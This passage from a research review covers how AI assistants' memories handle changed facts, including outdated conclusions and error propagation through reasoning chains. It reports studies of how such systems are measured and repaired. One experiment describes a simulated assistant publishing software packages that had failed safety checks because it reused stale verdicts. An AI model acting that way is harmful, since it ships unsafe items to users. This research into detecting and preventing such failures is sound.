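Some of the implied changes are ambiguous. In one Type II scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The model is expected to conclude that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on holiday or staying with family. In another, a user who once worried about coastal damp getting through the windows is sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the irrigation for agave plants, possibly at a second home. The formal definition of a conflict requires the new statement to rule out the old belief, but the automatic check on Type II pairs requires only a plausible common-sense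 dependency. Human reviewers then removed pairs that were only loosely connected. A model passes the direct question if it recognises that the old fact may no longer hold, but a vague answer to an ordinary request fails.

Going along with an outdated premise can also be harmless. A bicycle still needs maintenance while its owner's leg heals, so a maintenance plan that doesn't mention the leg is a decent answer, but STALE counts it as a failure. In another example from the test's instructions, the user asks for a new scenic cycling route to work tomorrow, and suggesting one would be a real mistake. The fall from 92% to 30% includes both kinds of failure, and the scores don't measure how many would have hurt anyone.

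The automatic judge is probably reliable. It agreed with human labels on 95.8% of 240 answers. On ordinary requests, its only errors were rejecting 7 of the 42 answers that people had accepted, so models' true scores there may be a little higher. However, the human labelers used the same rubric and the same account of what had changed as the judge, so the agreement doesn't show whether the scenarios themselves are sound.

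STALE also has no control run in which the user announces the change, so it can't be used to measure transmission. In *Supersede* (Patel, 2026), leading models scored 100% on artificial conversations in which every update was explicit and the whole history was in the context. Most of the difficulty in STALE therefore seems to come from having to work out that something has changed and from the length of the history. Less demanding tests also show smaller losses. *EvalMem* (2026) reports that seven memory systems averaged 7.3 points lower on a benchmark with changing facts than on LoCoMo, a standard test of recall from long conversations, though the two benchmarks differ in other ways too.

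### Deciding at write time what is out of date

LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems on STALE, often retrieved the new statement but still answered wrongly. The new statement was among the 20 entries it retrieved for 77.5% of direct and presupposing questions and 67.8% of ordinary requests. When the new statement was retrieved, the answer was still wrong for 56.1% of direct questions, 99.0% of presupposing questions and 78.6% of ordinary requests. The old statement ranked first in 84.5% of searches for presupposing questions, as expected, because those questions repeat its content.

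LightMem could have prevented this when the new statement arrived. Its top three related entries included the old one in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. The rest stayed in the store with the same standing as the new entries. In one trace, LightMem correctly said that a user had moved from Seattle to Austin, but then gave Seattle advice when a question assumed the user still lived in Seattle, because the old entry ranked first and the best Austin entry ranked tenth.

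Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM to make this decision when a statement arrives. It files what it learns under a fixed set of headings, such as current health and commute. For each new statement it does the following:

1. It extracts what has changed.
2. It collects older entries that the change might affect, including entries under other headings. A health problem prompts a check of the user's routine, for example.
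3. A model decides whether each of those entries still holds, is out of date, needs replacing, or is uncertain.
4. When a question comes in, CUPMEM answers only from entries that are still active and rejects premises that depend on outdated ones.

The overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model in both cases. Most of the gain came on questions that mention the old fact. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM scored 32% for Type I and 43% for Type II, below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. Correctly identifying outdated facts evidently doesn't ensure that a weak model will plan around them.

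The fixed headings may also inflate the result. Chao and colleagues designed them without using the benchmark's scenarios or topic list, but the headings and the benchmark both cover topics such as location and commuting, and a user's life may not fit either. Xiong and colleagues tested CUPMEM separately with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 Type II episodes. It scored 80.6% and used about 2 million tokens per episode. Their own method, which checks old entries only when an agent returns to a task, scored 58.9% with about a quarter as many tokens. The best of three other methods, which each used about a ninth as many tokens as CUPMEM, scored 33.3%.

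### Repairing an answer that ignores the update

Sun and He intervene later, after the model has drafted its answer. A standard way to check a draft is to list its claims and compare each with the evidence, but this works poorly when the outdated assumption is unstated. A list of weekend ideas for someone who has moved from Seattle to Austin may never say "you live in Seattle", although every suggestion depends on it. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts for outdated premises, it found them in 88% of answers to direct questions and all answers to presupposing questions, but only 38% of answers to ordinary requests. Giving it examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the last figure to 13%.

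Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also works in the opposite direction. It lists what has changed about the user and checks whether the draft fits the current value for each change. Before a proposed change can trigger a rewrite, ordinary code checks that each supporting quotation comes from a single entry and that the newer entry really is newer. The code can't check whether the newer statement replaces the older one.

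Claude Sonnet 5's drafts scored 39.5% on all 400 STALE scenarios. An earlier version of the repair system raised the score to 68.6%, and the full version raised it to 73.6%. On ordinary requests, the full version raised scores from 63.5% to 80.5% for Type I and from 49.0% to 75.5% for Type II, removing about half of the drafts' errors. Its rewrites used only information the system already had or could retrieve. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the step that identifies changes, scored 69.2%.

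StateAuditor's main drawback is that it corrects too much. On examples with no conflict, the earlier version wrongly declared facts out of date in 5% to 58% of cases, depending on the kind of example. The full version kept this to 5% or less, but it still rewrote 80% of conflict-free answers, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. A variant that only makes repairs rewrote 3% of them and scored 72.3% on STALE, which looks like a better tradeoff for everyday use. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, StateAuditor did not improve accuracy.

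### Training an agent to keep its notes current

Patel studied agents that keep their own notes. After each conversation, the agent rewrites a 300-character notes field and never sees the conversation again. The questions come from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations, and ask for the current value of something that changed. With two conversations per question, GPT-5.4 answered 92% of 78 questions correctly when it could read both conversations and 77% when it had only its notes. On a sample of 25 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from notes fell from 68% with two conversations to 28% with about 48. It was still 28% when the notes field was 24 times as large.

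Patel attributes the gap to updates, but the experiment had no comparison with facts that stayed the same. The quoted failures look like ordinary forgetting. For example, when asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 said it had no information about her. An agent that forgets a fact and admits it has missed the update, but it is less likely to cause errors downstream than one that confidently reports the old address.

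Patel then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 artificial conversations, rewarding it whenever its final answer gave the current value. Its score in training rose from 0.66 to 0.97 out of 1. On the 78 LongMemEval questions, it went from 7 correct answers (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%) in a single training run. The skill transferred only weakly from tidy artificial updates to the way people mention changes in conversation. Commercial systems may have improved much more. According to Patel, OpenAI reports that its memory system scores 75.1% on an internal test of updating outdated information, up from 9.4% in 2024, but it has not released the test or the method.

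## Experiments on conclusions stored before a fact was corrected

Correcting a note does not update the conclusions an assistant has already drawn from it. For instance, if a saved briefing for an embassy dinner names Starmer, the briefing stays wrong after someone changes the note to Burnham.

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm from conclusions stored before a fact was corrected, using a simulated supply-chain assistant. In each of 50 episodes, the assistant receives 24 facts, one per step, such as whether a port is open or a carrier has spare capacity. Six of the facts are wrong on arrival. The ports and companies have nonsense names, so the model can't know anything about them from training. As the facts come in, a language model (GPT-5.6 Luna in some runs, DeepSeek's Flash model in others) answers yes/no questions by fixed rules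 and saves each answer. Each first-level question depends on four facts, and later questions combine saved answers, up to five levels deep. Twenty steps after a fact arrives, software checks it and replaces it if it is wrong. At the end, the model answers the questions again.

When the software corrected the fact but left the outdated conclusion in memory, 90.7% of 462 test answers were right. Removing the conclusion raised that to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated conclusion of the same form and length gave 99.1%, so the lower accuracy came from the old conclusion's content, not the extra line of text.

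The harm grew with the delay before correction, which Chae and colleagues set at 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps. With a short delay, the software usually replaces a wrong fact before the model has used it. After 20 steps, the memory already holds answers to most of the questions that depend on that fact. At that delay, correcting only the facts produced more wrong final answers per episode than also repairing the conclusions, by 0.22 for Luna and 0.14 for DeepSeek. The 95% interval for Luna runs from 0.04 to 0.40, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect is also limited in this testbed because each episode contains a fixed number of questions.

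Depth also mattered. The next table shows the number of wrong final answers per episode. "Full repair" means that the software withdraws every conclusion downstream of a corrected fact and the model works each one out again.

| Levels of conclusions | Luna, no repair | Luna, full repair | DeepSeek, no repair | DeepSeek, full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
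| 3 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

With one level there is almost nothing to repair, because the prompt for a first-level question contains the corrected facts and the model answers afresh. From the second level up, the prompt contains saved answers, some of them out of date. Each further level adds errors, but fewer each time. For Luna, the increases are 0.40, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.10. Even at five levels, six wrong facts leave Luna with about one wrong final answer. Chae and colleagues built the chain on a fact that was still wrong when the chain formed, which makes errors more common than choosing a fact at random would.

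### Why most dependent conclusions were still right

For each corrected fact, Chae and colleagues count three sets of saved conclusions: those that depended on the fact when the model drew them, those whose true answer changes with the correction, and those whose saved answer is now wrong. With DeepSeek, the first set contained 2,630 conclusions over all episodes and depths. The true answer changed for 682 of them (26%), and the same 682 were wrong in memory. This 26% is a direct measurement of the quantity called m in the arithmetic of masking. There were 1,500 corrections, so on average 1.8 saved conclusions depended on each corrected fact, and the correction made 0.45 of them wrong.

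A rule with two inputs shows what happened to the rest. Suppose a project is ready to launch if the port is open (A) or the carrier has capacity (B), and the assistant has the wrong value for A.

| A, before and after correction | B | Saved answer | True answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| true → false | true | yes | yes |
| true → false | false | yes | **no** |
| false → true | true | yes | yes |
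| false → true | false | no | **yes** |

A saved conclusion goes out of date only when B is false. If B is equally likely to be true or false, half the saved conclusions stay correct.

The same reasoning applies to the testbed's longer rules. One is true when at least two of four conditions hold. A change in one condition matters only if exactly one of the other three holds, which is the case in 3 of the 8 possible combinations. The other three first-level rules also pass on a change 3/8 of the time, if the facts are independent and equally likely to be true or false. Every later rule combines two saved answers and passes on a change about half the time. One wrong fact at the bottom of a chain should therefore cause, on average, 3/8 of a wrong conclusion at the first level, 3/16 at the second and 3/32 at the third. The total never exceeds 3/4, however long the chain. This is a rough model,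 but it explains why the errors in the first table grow more slowly with each level.

Luna's three sets (2,651, 682 and 681) are nearly the same sizes as DeepSeek's, but the last two do not fully overlap because Luna sometimes misapplied a rule. In one episode, a project needed two of four conditions to count as launch ready. Two held, but Luna saved "no". A later correction made a third condition hold, so the true answer stayed "yes" and the saved answer was wrong both before and after. Seventeen conclusions were like this. In 18 others, the true answer changed to the one Luna had already saved by mistake.

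### Chains in which nothing masks the change

An "or" rule can still give the right answer when one input is wrong, but a chain of lookups, such as the one from prime minister to spouse to birthplace, almost never does.

Chae and colleagues tested such chains on MemoryAgentBench's lists of facts and later updates. Hu, Wang and McAuley built those lists for *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025), using MQuAKE's pairs of a true fact and an invented replacement. They also reused MQuAKE's questions, such as where a person's spouse died. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, the model answers a question partway through the list and saves the intermediate entity (the spouse). It then receives an update and answers the question again at the end of the list. The table covers the shorter lists and only the questions whose saved entity the update had made wrong.

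| Order of the two values | Model | Correct with nothing saved | Correct with the old entity left in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented value first, true value as the update | Luna | 92.1% | 55.3% |
| Invented value first, true value as the update | DeepSeek | 97.4% | 76.3% |
| True value first, invented value as the update | Luna | 94.6% | 8.1% |
| True value first, invented value as the update | DeepSeek | 100% | 5.4% |

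The corrected fact was in memory in every case, and the models still followed the saved entity. The loss of accuracy is far greater in the lower two rows, probably because the models' weights also support the old value there. The weights also support the old value when a fact changes after a model's training cutoff. The benchmark's faulty official answers don't seem to affect this result, since both models did well on the same questions with nothing saved. When the saved entity was still valid after the update, saving it did not reduce accuracy in the main test (the upper two rows).

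Across these lists, the true value changed for 94% to 100% of the saved entities that depended on an updated fact, compared with 26% in the supply-chain testbed. On lookups, almost all conclusions therefore need repair, so repairing only those that do saves little work.

Safety checks behave the same way. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated an assistant that publishes items such as software packages and datasets. The assistant checks each item before publishing it and saves the verdict. An item passes only if everything it depends on passes, so a single failure at any level changes the verdict from "passed" to "failed". Later a user mentions, for instance, that a signing key has been revoked, but doesn't name the packages that depend on it.

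These are missed updates in the strict sense, because every saved verdict was true when the assistant wrote it. When the assistant ran on GPT-6 Luna and was told to reuse what its memory establishes, it published 55% of the failing items one step away from the failure, 61% of those two steps away and 71% of those three or more steps away. The risk of publishing a failing item therefore rises with distance, whereas in the yes/no testbed the error shrinks at each level. Distance matters because the failed key and the distant package rarely end up in the same prompt. When the prompt didn't mention the failure and the assistant relied on an outdated verdict without checking, it published 645 of 657 failing items. When the prompt did mention the failure, it published 199 of 318, so the mention helped but often wasn't enough.

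The instruction to rely on memory accounts for part of this. On a smaller version of the test, the assistant published 89.5% of the failing downstream items when told to publish anything its memory showed as passing, and 40.5% without that instruction. Under the same instruction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash published 20%, compared with 62% for GPT-6 Luna.

Tests with small memories understate the harm from outdated conclusions because the model often sees the correction too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested 100 cases, each with six saved memories and one new piece of evidence that overturned the first link of a short chain. Their full system got 3 of 300 questions wrong. Without the step that traces downstream effects, it got 11 wrong, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.057). The prompt had room for five entries and nearly always included the new evidence, so the model could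 see that the old conclusion no longer held. Similarly, in the supply-chain testbed, Luna's errors without repair fell from 0.68 to 0.32 per episode when the software fetched up to 16 entries for a higher-level question instead of 2, presumably because the corrected facts were among them.

### What a memory has to record

Full repair works, but in the supply-chain testbed it required 10.8 recalculations per episode, most of which returned the answer already in memory. To skip those, the software needs to identify which inputs determine the answer. Chae and colleagues use a certificate, a set of inputs whose values guarantee the saved answer whatever the other inputs are.

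In the launch rule, when A and B are both true, the saved answer is "yes". B alone is a certificate, because the answer is "yes" for any value of A. If the software records only the link from B and A is corrected to false, the software doesn't recalculate, and doesn't need to. If B is later corrected to false too, the software recalculates from both inputs and saves "no". The certificate for "no" must contain both A and B.

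A more obvious test links an input to a conclusion only if changing that input alone would flip the answer. When A and B are both true and either is enough for a "yes", changing just one would not flip the answer, so the test records no links. After A is corrected to false, the answer depends entirely on B, but memory holds no link from B, so the "yes" stays when B also becomes false. In the experiments, this test reached only 83% to 85% of the conclusions that had become wrong.

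Chae and colleagues prove two propositions about when partial records are enough. The first concerns rules in which each input can push the answer in only one direction, such as "and", "or" and "at least two of four". If one fact changes and every saved answer was right before the change, then every conclusion whose true answer changes can be reached from that fact by following only links from inputs that agreed with the saved answer. This is because a "yes" can become "no" only if an input that supported "yes" stops supporting it.

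The second proposition covers any fixed rule and any sequence of corrections, including several at once. Every saved answer matches the current facts after each correction if three conditions hold: the model calculates each answer correctly from its inputs, the record contains a certificate for each answer, and after each correction the software recalculates, in order, everything reachable through the recorded links, using all the current inputs. Simulations on 20,000 random systems for each type of rule found no exceptions.

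Language models are good at picking certificates. Chae and colleagues had a model list the memories that materially supported each conclusion. At five levels, its links covered about half of the dependent conclusions but reached 95% of the wrong ones with Luna and all of them with DeepSeek. The same number of links chosen at random reached about two thirds of the wrong ones. Listing the memories used about 102,000 tokens per episode and saved some 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of recalculation, so in a memory this small, recalculating everything takes fewer tokens. Where the rule is already coded in the software, the software can log the links itself, using 384 bytes per episode.

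McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, traces the idea of storing reasons alongside conclusions to a thesis that Jon Doyle wrote at MIT in 1978 and published the next year. The thesis described a truth maintenance system, a separate module that manages the beliefs of a problem-solving program. The module keeps records, which Doyle calls "reasons" or "justifications", of what the program computed from what, so that it can trace the consequences of a change. For the launch rule, it would hold two justifications for "yes", one from A and one from B. If A were removed, B would still justify "yes", and if B were removed too, the module would withdraw "yes". Doyle's programs stated their inferences explicitly, but a language model's memory consists of sentences, so something has to work out from them which conclusion depends on which fact.

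### Competing ways to repair

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes withdrawing every stored item that depends on a changed source at once, then rebuilding those judged worth the effort. An item returns to use only if it passes a check and the items it depends on have also returned. The paper also tested six existing memory systems, which left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available for use. These figures count every such item as a failure, even if its content is still right. The paper estimates a smaller effect on tasks. Leaving everything in place lowered a score by 2.8 to 5.6 points out of 100, but that score is calculated from missing and outdated items, not from whether tasks succeeded.

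*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a gentler method, which starts with a failed task and a diagnosis of the faulty memory. The method deletes that memory, keeps any conclusion that has at least one support the fault did not touch, and reruns only the steps that affect the final answer. On 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases with GPT-4o, it recovered 85.3% of the failed tasks, compared with 34.0% for deleting the retrieved memories without tracing their effects. But 26.6% of the recovered cases failed again when the last question was repeated with the repaired memory, and the rate was 78.1% for cases involving outdated facts. Rerunning every step cut the overall recurrence rate to 7.1% but took 24 model calls per case instead of about 6.

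Chae and colleagues put the core rule of each method into their testbed. The table averages over chains of one, three and five levels.

| What the software does after a correction | Recalculations per episode (Luna) | Wrong final answers, Luna | Wrong final answers, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Withdraws all dependent conclusions, recalculates none | 0 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
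| Keeps any conclusion with one untouched support (rollback) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Follows random links | 6.6 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Follows one minimal certificate | 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Follows links listed by a language model | 6.0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Recalculates all dependent conclusions (MemoRepair) | 10.8 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Withdrawing the dependent conclusions without recalculating them did worse than leaving them in place. About three quarters of them were still right, and without them the model probably had to guess at the higher-level questions. On the lookup chains, withdrawing the conclusions was enough, because the model could find the answer again from the list of facts.

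The rollback rule repaired nothing here because every conclusion had at least two inputs, and a single correction left at least one untouched. Keeping a conclusion while one input is untouched works when two sources each give full evidence for it, but fails for "A and B", where a false A makes the answer "no" whatever B is. The comparison therefore puts the rule at a disadvantage, since it was designed for the first kind of support, but an assistant's real conclusions include both kinds.

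### When the links are missing

All of these methods depend on a record of how conclusions were derived. *MemTX* (2026), which repairs memory by following recorded derivations, lists its inability to repair unrecorded ones as a built-in limit. *REVISE* (2026) handles gaps in the record by recalculating more than necessary, up to a full restart of the task.

Tether, a system added to the publishing assistant, records what each verdict rests on when the assistant saves it. Before showing the assistant a verdict, Tether marks it as unsettled if anything underneath it has failed or has a newer version. When users stated the dependencies in the same message that asked for the check, Tether cut the share of failing downstream items that the assistant published from 62% to 0.3%, with 37% fewer checks than checking everything. When the dependencies came up in a separate conversation before the check,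 Tether recorded 84% of the links and the assistant published 9.4% of the failing items. When that conversation came after the check, the figures were 66% and 22.1%. The assistant published 1 of the 370 items with a complete chain of links and 40 of the 81 with a link missing.

The supply-chain testbed has a similar weakness. When the software failed to fetch each required input a quarter of the time, Luna averaged 1.76 wrong answers per episode with full repair and 2.32 without it. When no inputs were missing, it averaged 0.04 with repair and 0.68 without. Retrieval failures did more harm than outdated conclusions, and repair could not undo the harm from those failures.

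Other features of the testbed make repair look easier than it would be in practice. Each correction arrives on schedule and names the fact it replaces. The rules are explicit, the answers are "yes" or "no", and an episode holds about ten saved conclusions. A saved summary of a customer's history might contain thirty claims, and Chae and colleagues note that each would need its own certificate. If the assistant stores the summary as a single entry, a change to any claim's source requires rewriting the whole entry.

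## Experiments that plant an error and follow it through later steps

In the supply-chain testbed, software corrected every wrong fact on schedule, but models often have to notice earlier errors on their own. To measure how often they do, researchers insert a wrong statement at a known step in a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compare the result with a clean run that has the correct statement at that step. The difference in error rate is the transmission. The share of planted runs that still end correctly indicates whether c, the repair rate in the recovery formula, is close to zero. TRACK had no such clean run, so its count of propagated errors could reflect order alone.

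*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) applies this design to agents. After the model writes its first tool call, software changes one detail before executing it, such as replacing London with Manchester or shifting a date by 180 days. The agent receives a valid result for the wrong city or date and can catch the error only by reading that result closely. An outdated intermediate fact has much the same effect.

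### Four steps, scored alone and in sequence

Some experiments plant no error and instead pass the model's own earlier answers, including any mistakes, to later steps. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 four-step multiple-choice questions for *Omanic*. One asks which political party was founded in the year 1968 minus n in the home country of the person who wrote *Candida*, where n is the number of ways to choose three people from seven. The answers to the four steps are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

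Gu and colleagues scored each step in two ways, giving the model either the right answers to the earlier steps or its own answers. On the fourth step, models that answered without written reasoning were wrong 28.3% of the time when given the right earlier answers and 33.0% of the time when given their own, a gap of 4.7 percentage points averaged over several models.

The gap is small given how many mistakes came before it. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, all from early 2026, each got 85% to 91% of the first three steps right. If those errors were independent, 30% to 37% of chains had a wrong answer before the fourth step. If every earlier mistake had made the fourth step wrong, the gap would have been more than 20 points. So an earlier mistake seems to have raised the chance of a wrong final step by about 15 points. In the remaining cases, the model would have gotten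 the final step wrong anyway or the mistake didn't affect it.

The multiple-choice format probably explains much of this masking. All four options for the *Candida* question are Irish parties, so a model that took Shaw for an Englishman would still pick an Irish party. Open questions don't restrict the answers this way, so a missed update should cause more downstream error there than these figures suggest.

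Written reasoning raised accuracy on the fourth step from 66–68% to 78–80% for the three named models, but it couldn't replace missing facts. It raised accuracy on whole questions by 21.9 points when a model had answered all four single questions correctly, but lowered it by 0.7 points when the model had got three of them wrong. A model that never received an update also lacks the fact it needs, and longer reasoning won't supply the new value.

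### A false statement in the question

In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the error into the user's message. They added plausible but wrong equations, made by changing a number, changing an operator or swapping two operands, to 400 mathematics questions. They scored each model only on questions it had already answered correctly without the wrong equations, so the model had the knowledge to reject them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight models. The first column is below 100 because answers vary between runs.

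| Model | No false equations | False equations | False equations, told to correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0 | 85.6 | 88.2 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 95.2 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.2 90B | 96.4 | 56.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 71.7 | 40.7 | 26.8 |

Without instructions, the models tried to correct the false equations in 14.5% of cases. When explicitly told to correct them, the models did so properly in 48.25% of cases, made a faulty correction in 34.75% and made none in 17%. The smallest model did worse with the instruction than without it, because it mostly replaced one wrong equation with another.

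Feng, Wang and colleagues found that corrections worked best within the first tenth of the reasoning steps and progressively less well after that. Forcing the right correction into the first step raised Llama-3.2 11B's accuracy from 38% to 77%, still short of its original 88%. A correct statement inserted after the first tenth could leave the 1B model worse off than no correction. The same should hold for missed updates, since a model that learns of Burnham's appointment halfway through a briefing has already written several paragraphs that assume Starmer still holds the post.

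As a remedy, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples in which the first step corrects the user's mistake. Combined with the instruction, this raised its accuracy on questions with false equations to 95.7% but lowered its accuracy on clean questions by about two points. In every training example, however, the user was wrong and the model's own knowledge was right, so this training would favour the old value when a fact has changed, as would Lai and Huang's prompt to prioritize the model's own knowledge.

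*PHRBench* (2026) covers newer models and more subjects. It pairs 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming with one true passage and several false ones, as if an earlier program in a chain had written them. Across 18 models, the false passages lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.2 fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. The benchmark also classifies what each answer does with the false premise, whatever its final result:

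| Model | Accepts the premise | Works around it | Corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 55% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 28% | 39% |

Correcting the premise didn't guarantee a right answer. Qwen3-235B corrected the premise and reached the right answer in 24.9% of its responses, the highest rate of any model, and 11 of the 18 models did both less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.2's 4% may understate how often it noticed the error, because its answers averaged 45 tokens, which leaves little room to point one out.

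*PHRBench* also reports that larger models lose more accuracy to false passages, but larger models also start with more right answers. Qwen2.5 lost 4 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 8 points at 72 billion, about 16% of its right answers in both cases. In the Qwen3 family, the proportion rose with size, from 5% to 19%.

The kind of falsehood made a large difference. Passages that misreported the conditions of the task did the most harm, while passages built on outdated scientific theories left models with about 98% of their normal accuracy. The second result doesn't show that missed updates are harmless, because training data explains at length why scientists abandoned those theories. A model trained before July 2026 has no training data on why Starmer is no longer prime minister, so it treats the old fact as current.

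### Snowballing, before and after reasoning models

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether one false statement leads a language model to make more. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models answered in the first word more than 95% of the time, were usually wrong, and then invented evidence for their answers. GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677, but the product is 9,685. Asked about these false claims in a fresh session, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 87%. This suggests that the models often made the second error to stay consistent with the first.

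Asking the models to think step by step cut their error rates sharply, to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime number questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. Of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, 95% contained a snowballed claim.

Reasoning models work step by step by default, so they avoid the main trigger for snowballing in these tests, which is having to commit to an answer in the first word. They also withstand some misleading statements better. When Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, told models that the answer lay in two documents that did not contain it, Qwen3-8B was more robust with its thinking mode on. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test of false statements in long conversations, reasoning models clearly differed from models without reasoning, but more reasoning effort did not consistently lower their rate of false statements.

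A reasoning model can also commit to a mistake early in its reasoning. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, examined 484 wrong answers to hard mathematics problems from four reasoning models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. In 89% of these answers, the reasoning contained an early wrong assumption or leap that later checking failed to undo. For the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was 80%. Both percentages cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often models make such a mistake and then recover.

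Chen and colleagues then tested where to intervene by cutting the reasoning off and having the model write a new continuation. With GPT-OSS-20B, 17.5% of continuations reached the right answer when the cut came just before the wrong assumption. When they kept the assumption and restarted from a later passage where the model was checking its work, 6.7% did. The other models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. So removing a wrong statement works better than leaving it in place and trying to correct it later. This agrees with the memory experiments, where deleting the old entry worked better than labelling it.

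Restarting works only if the wrong statement came from the text. For example, if an assistant's draft names Starmer but the context now contains an article about Burnham, deleting the draft and restarting should help. The model will produce Starmer's name from its weights on every restart if nothing in the context mentions Burnham.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

How often models recover from an error depends heavily on its source. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-4B as the models worked on school-level word problems and harder competition problems.

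The R1 models rarely remarked on the planted error. On the word problems, they openly corrected it less than 6% of the time, and their written reasoning often ended at a wrong total. Yet the final answer was right in 55% to 78% of cases. In one run, the reasoning concluded that the answer was $20, but the model then answered $18, which was correct. Qwen3-4B fixed the error in its reasoning more often, in 43% of the word problems and 82% of the competition problems. The models still recovered on newly written problems, which rules out memorised answers. They also still recovered when the experimenters hid the original question, so they weren't simply solving the problem again.

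The models recovered from their own mistakes much less often than from planted ones. Phan and colleagues also ran the models without planting errors and counted how often reasoning that ended at a wrong conclusion was followed by a right answer. This happened in at most 1.9% of all runs. Among only the runs whose reasoning went wrong, which is the fairer comparison, the recovery rate works out to 0% to 11%.

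Part of this contrast is selection. The planted slips went into problems that the models usually solve, while their own errors cluster on the problems they find hard. Any mistake that a model fixed before finishing its reasoning also counts as correct reasoning here, so the low figure covers only the errors that survived. But other experiments point the same way:

- *RiddleBench* (2025) had QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, judge flawed solutions to logic puzzles. It flagged 44.1% of another model's and 17.3% of its own.
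- *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on reasoning with planted errors followed by corrections. They learned to fix planted errors reliably, but the skill did not extend to the errors they made themselves.
- *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters solved fewer than 40% of problems even after learning where their error was.

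Asking a model to review its work can make its answers worse overall. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, one round of self-correction by five models without a thinking mode made 342 answers worse and 233 better. When a model changed a right answer to a wrong one, it was usually because it had identified an error that wasn't there. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that the problem may persist in more capable models. In its tests, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model fixed their own errors about 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model, perhaps because the few errors a strong model makes are hard to spot.

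An outdated fact is much more like one of the model's own errors than a planted error. "3 + 4 = 6" contradicts the model's training data, whereas "the prime minister is Keir Starmer" agrees with it if the model was trained before the change. The 55% to 78% recovery rate is therefore far too optimistic for missed updates. Even the 0% to 11% rate may be too optimistic, because a model can check arithmetic by redoing the sum but can't work out who became prime minister by reasoning alone.

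The separate-session test from the snowballing experiments has the same limit. GPT-4 could recognize its false factors because it had learned division in training, but a model trained before a new prime minister took office has not learned who that is.

Confidence gives some warning of faulty reasoning. Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, tracked two reasoning models' confidence in each token on mathematics problems. Runs that ended wrong began slightly more confident than runs that ended right, and became less confident than them only in the last third. A small program used these traces to decide whether to stop, recheck or start over, and was right 92.6% of the time when it stopped with high confidence. In Elbadry and colleagues' tests, however, uncertainty gave almost no warning of outdated facts.

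### Do errors grow as agents pass work along?

A second agent might catch mistakes that a model misses in its own work. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) built chains of two or three agents, giving each agent the question and everything the earlier agents had written. They ran 500 chains on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire, and scored each response from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims. The score combines similarity to a list of reference facts with a language model's judgement, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of the claims are false.

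They measured the change in score from one agent to the next and an overall amplification factor, the last agent's score divided by the first agent's. A factor above 1 means errors grew along the chain.

| Chain | First agent | Last agent | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.84 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.64 |

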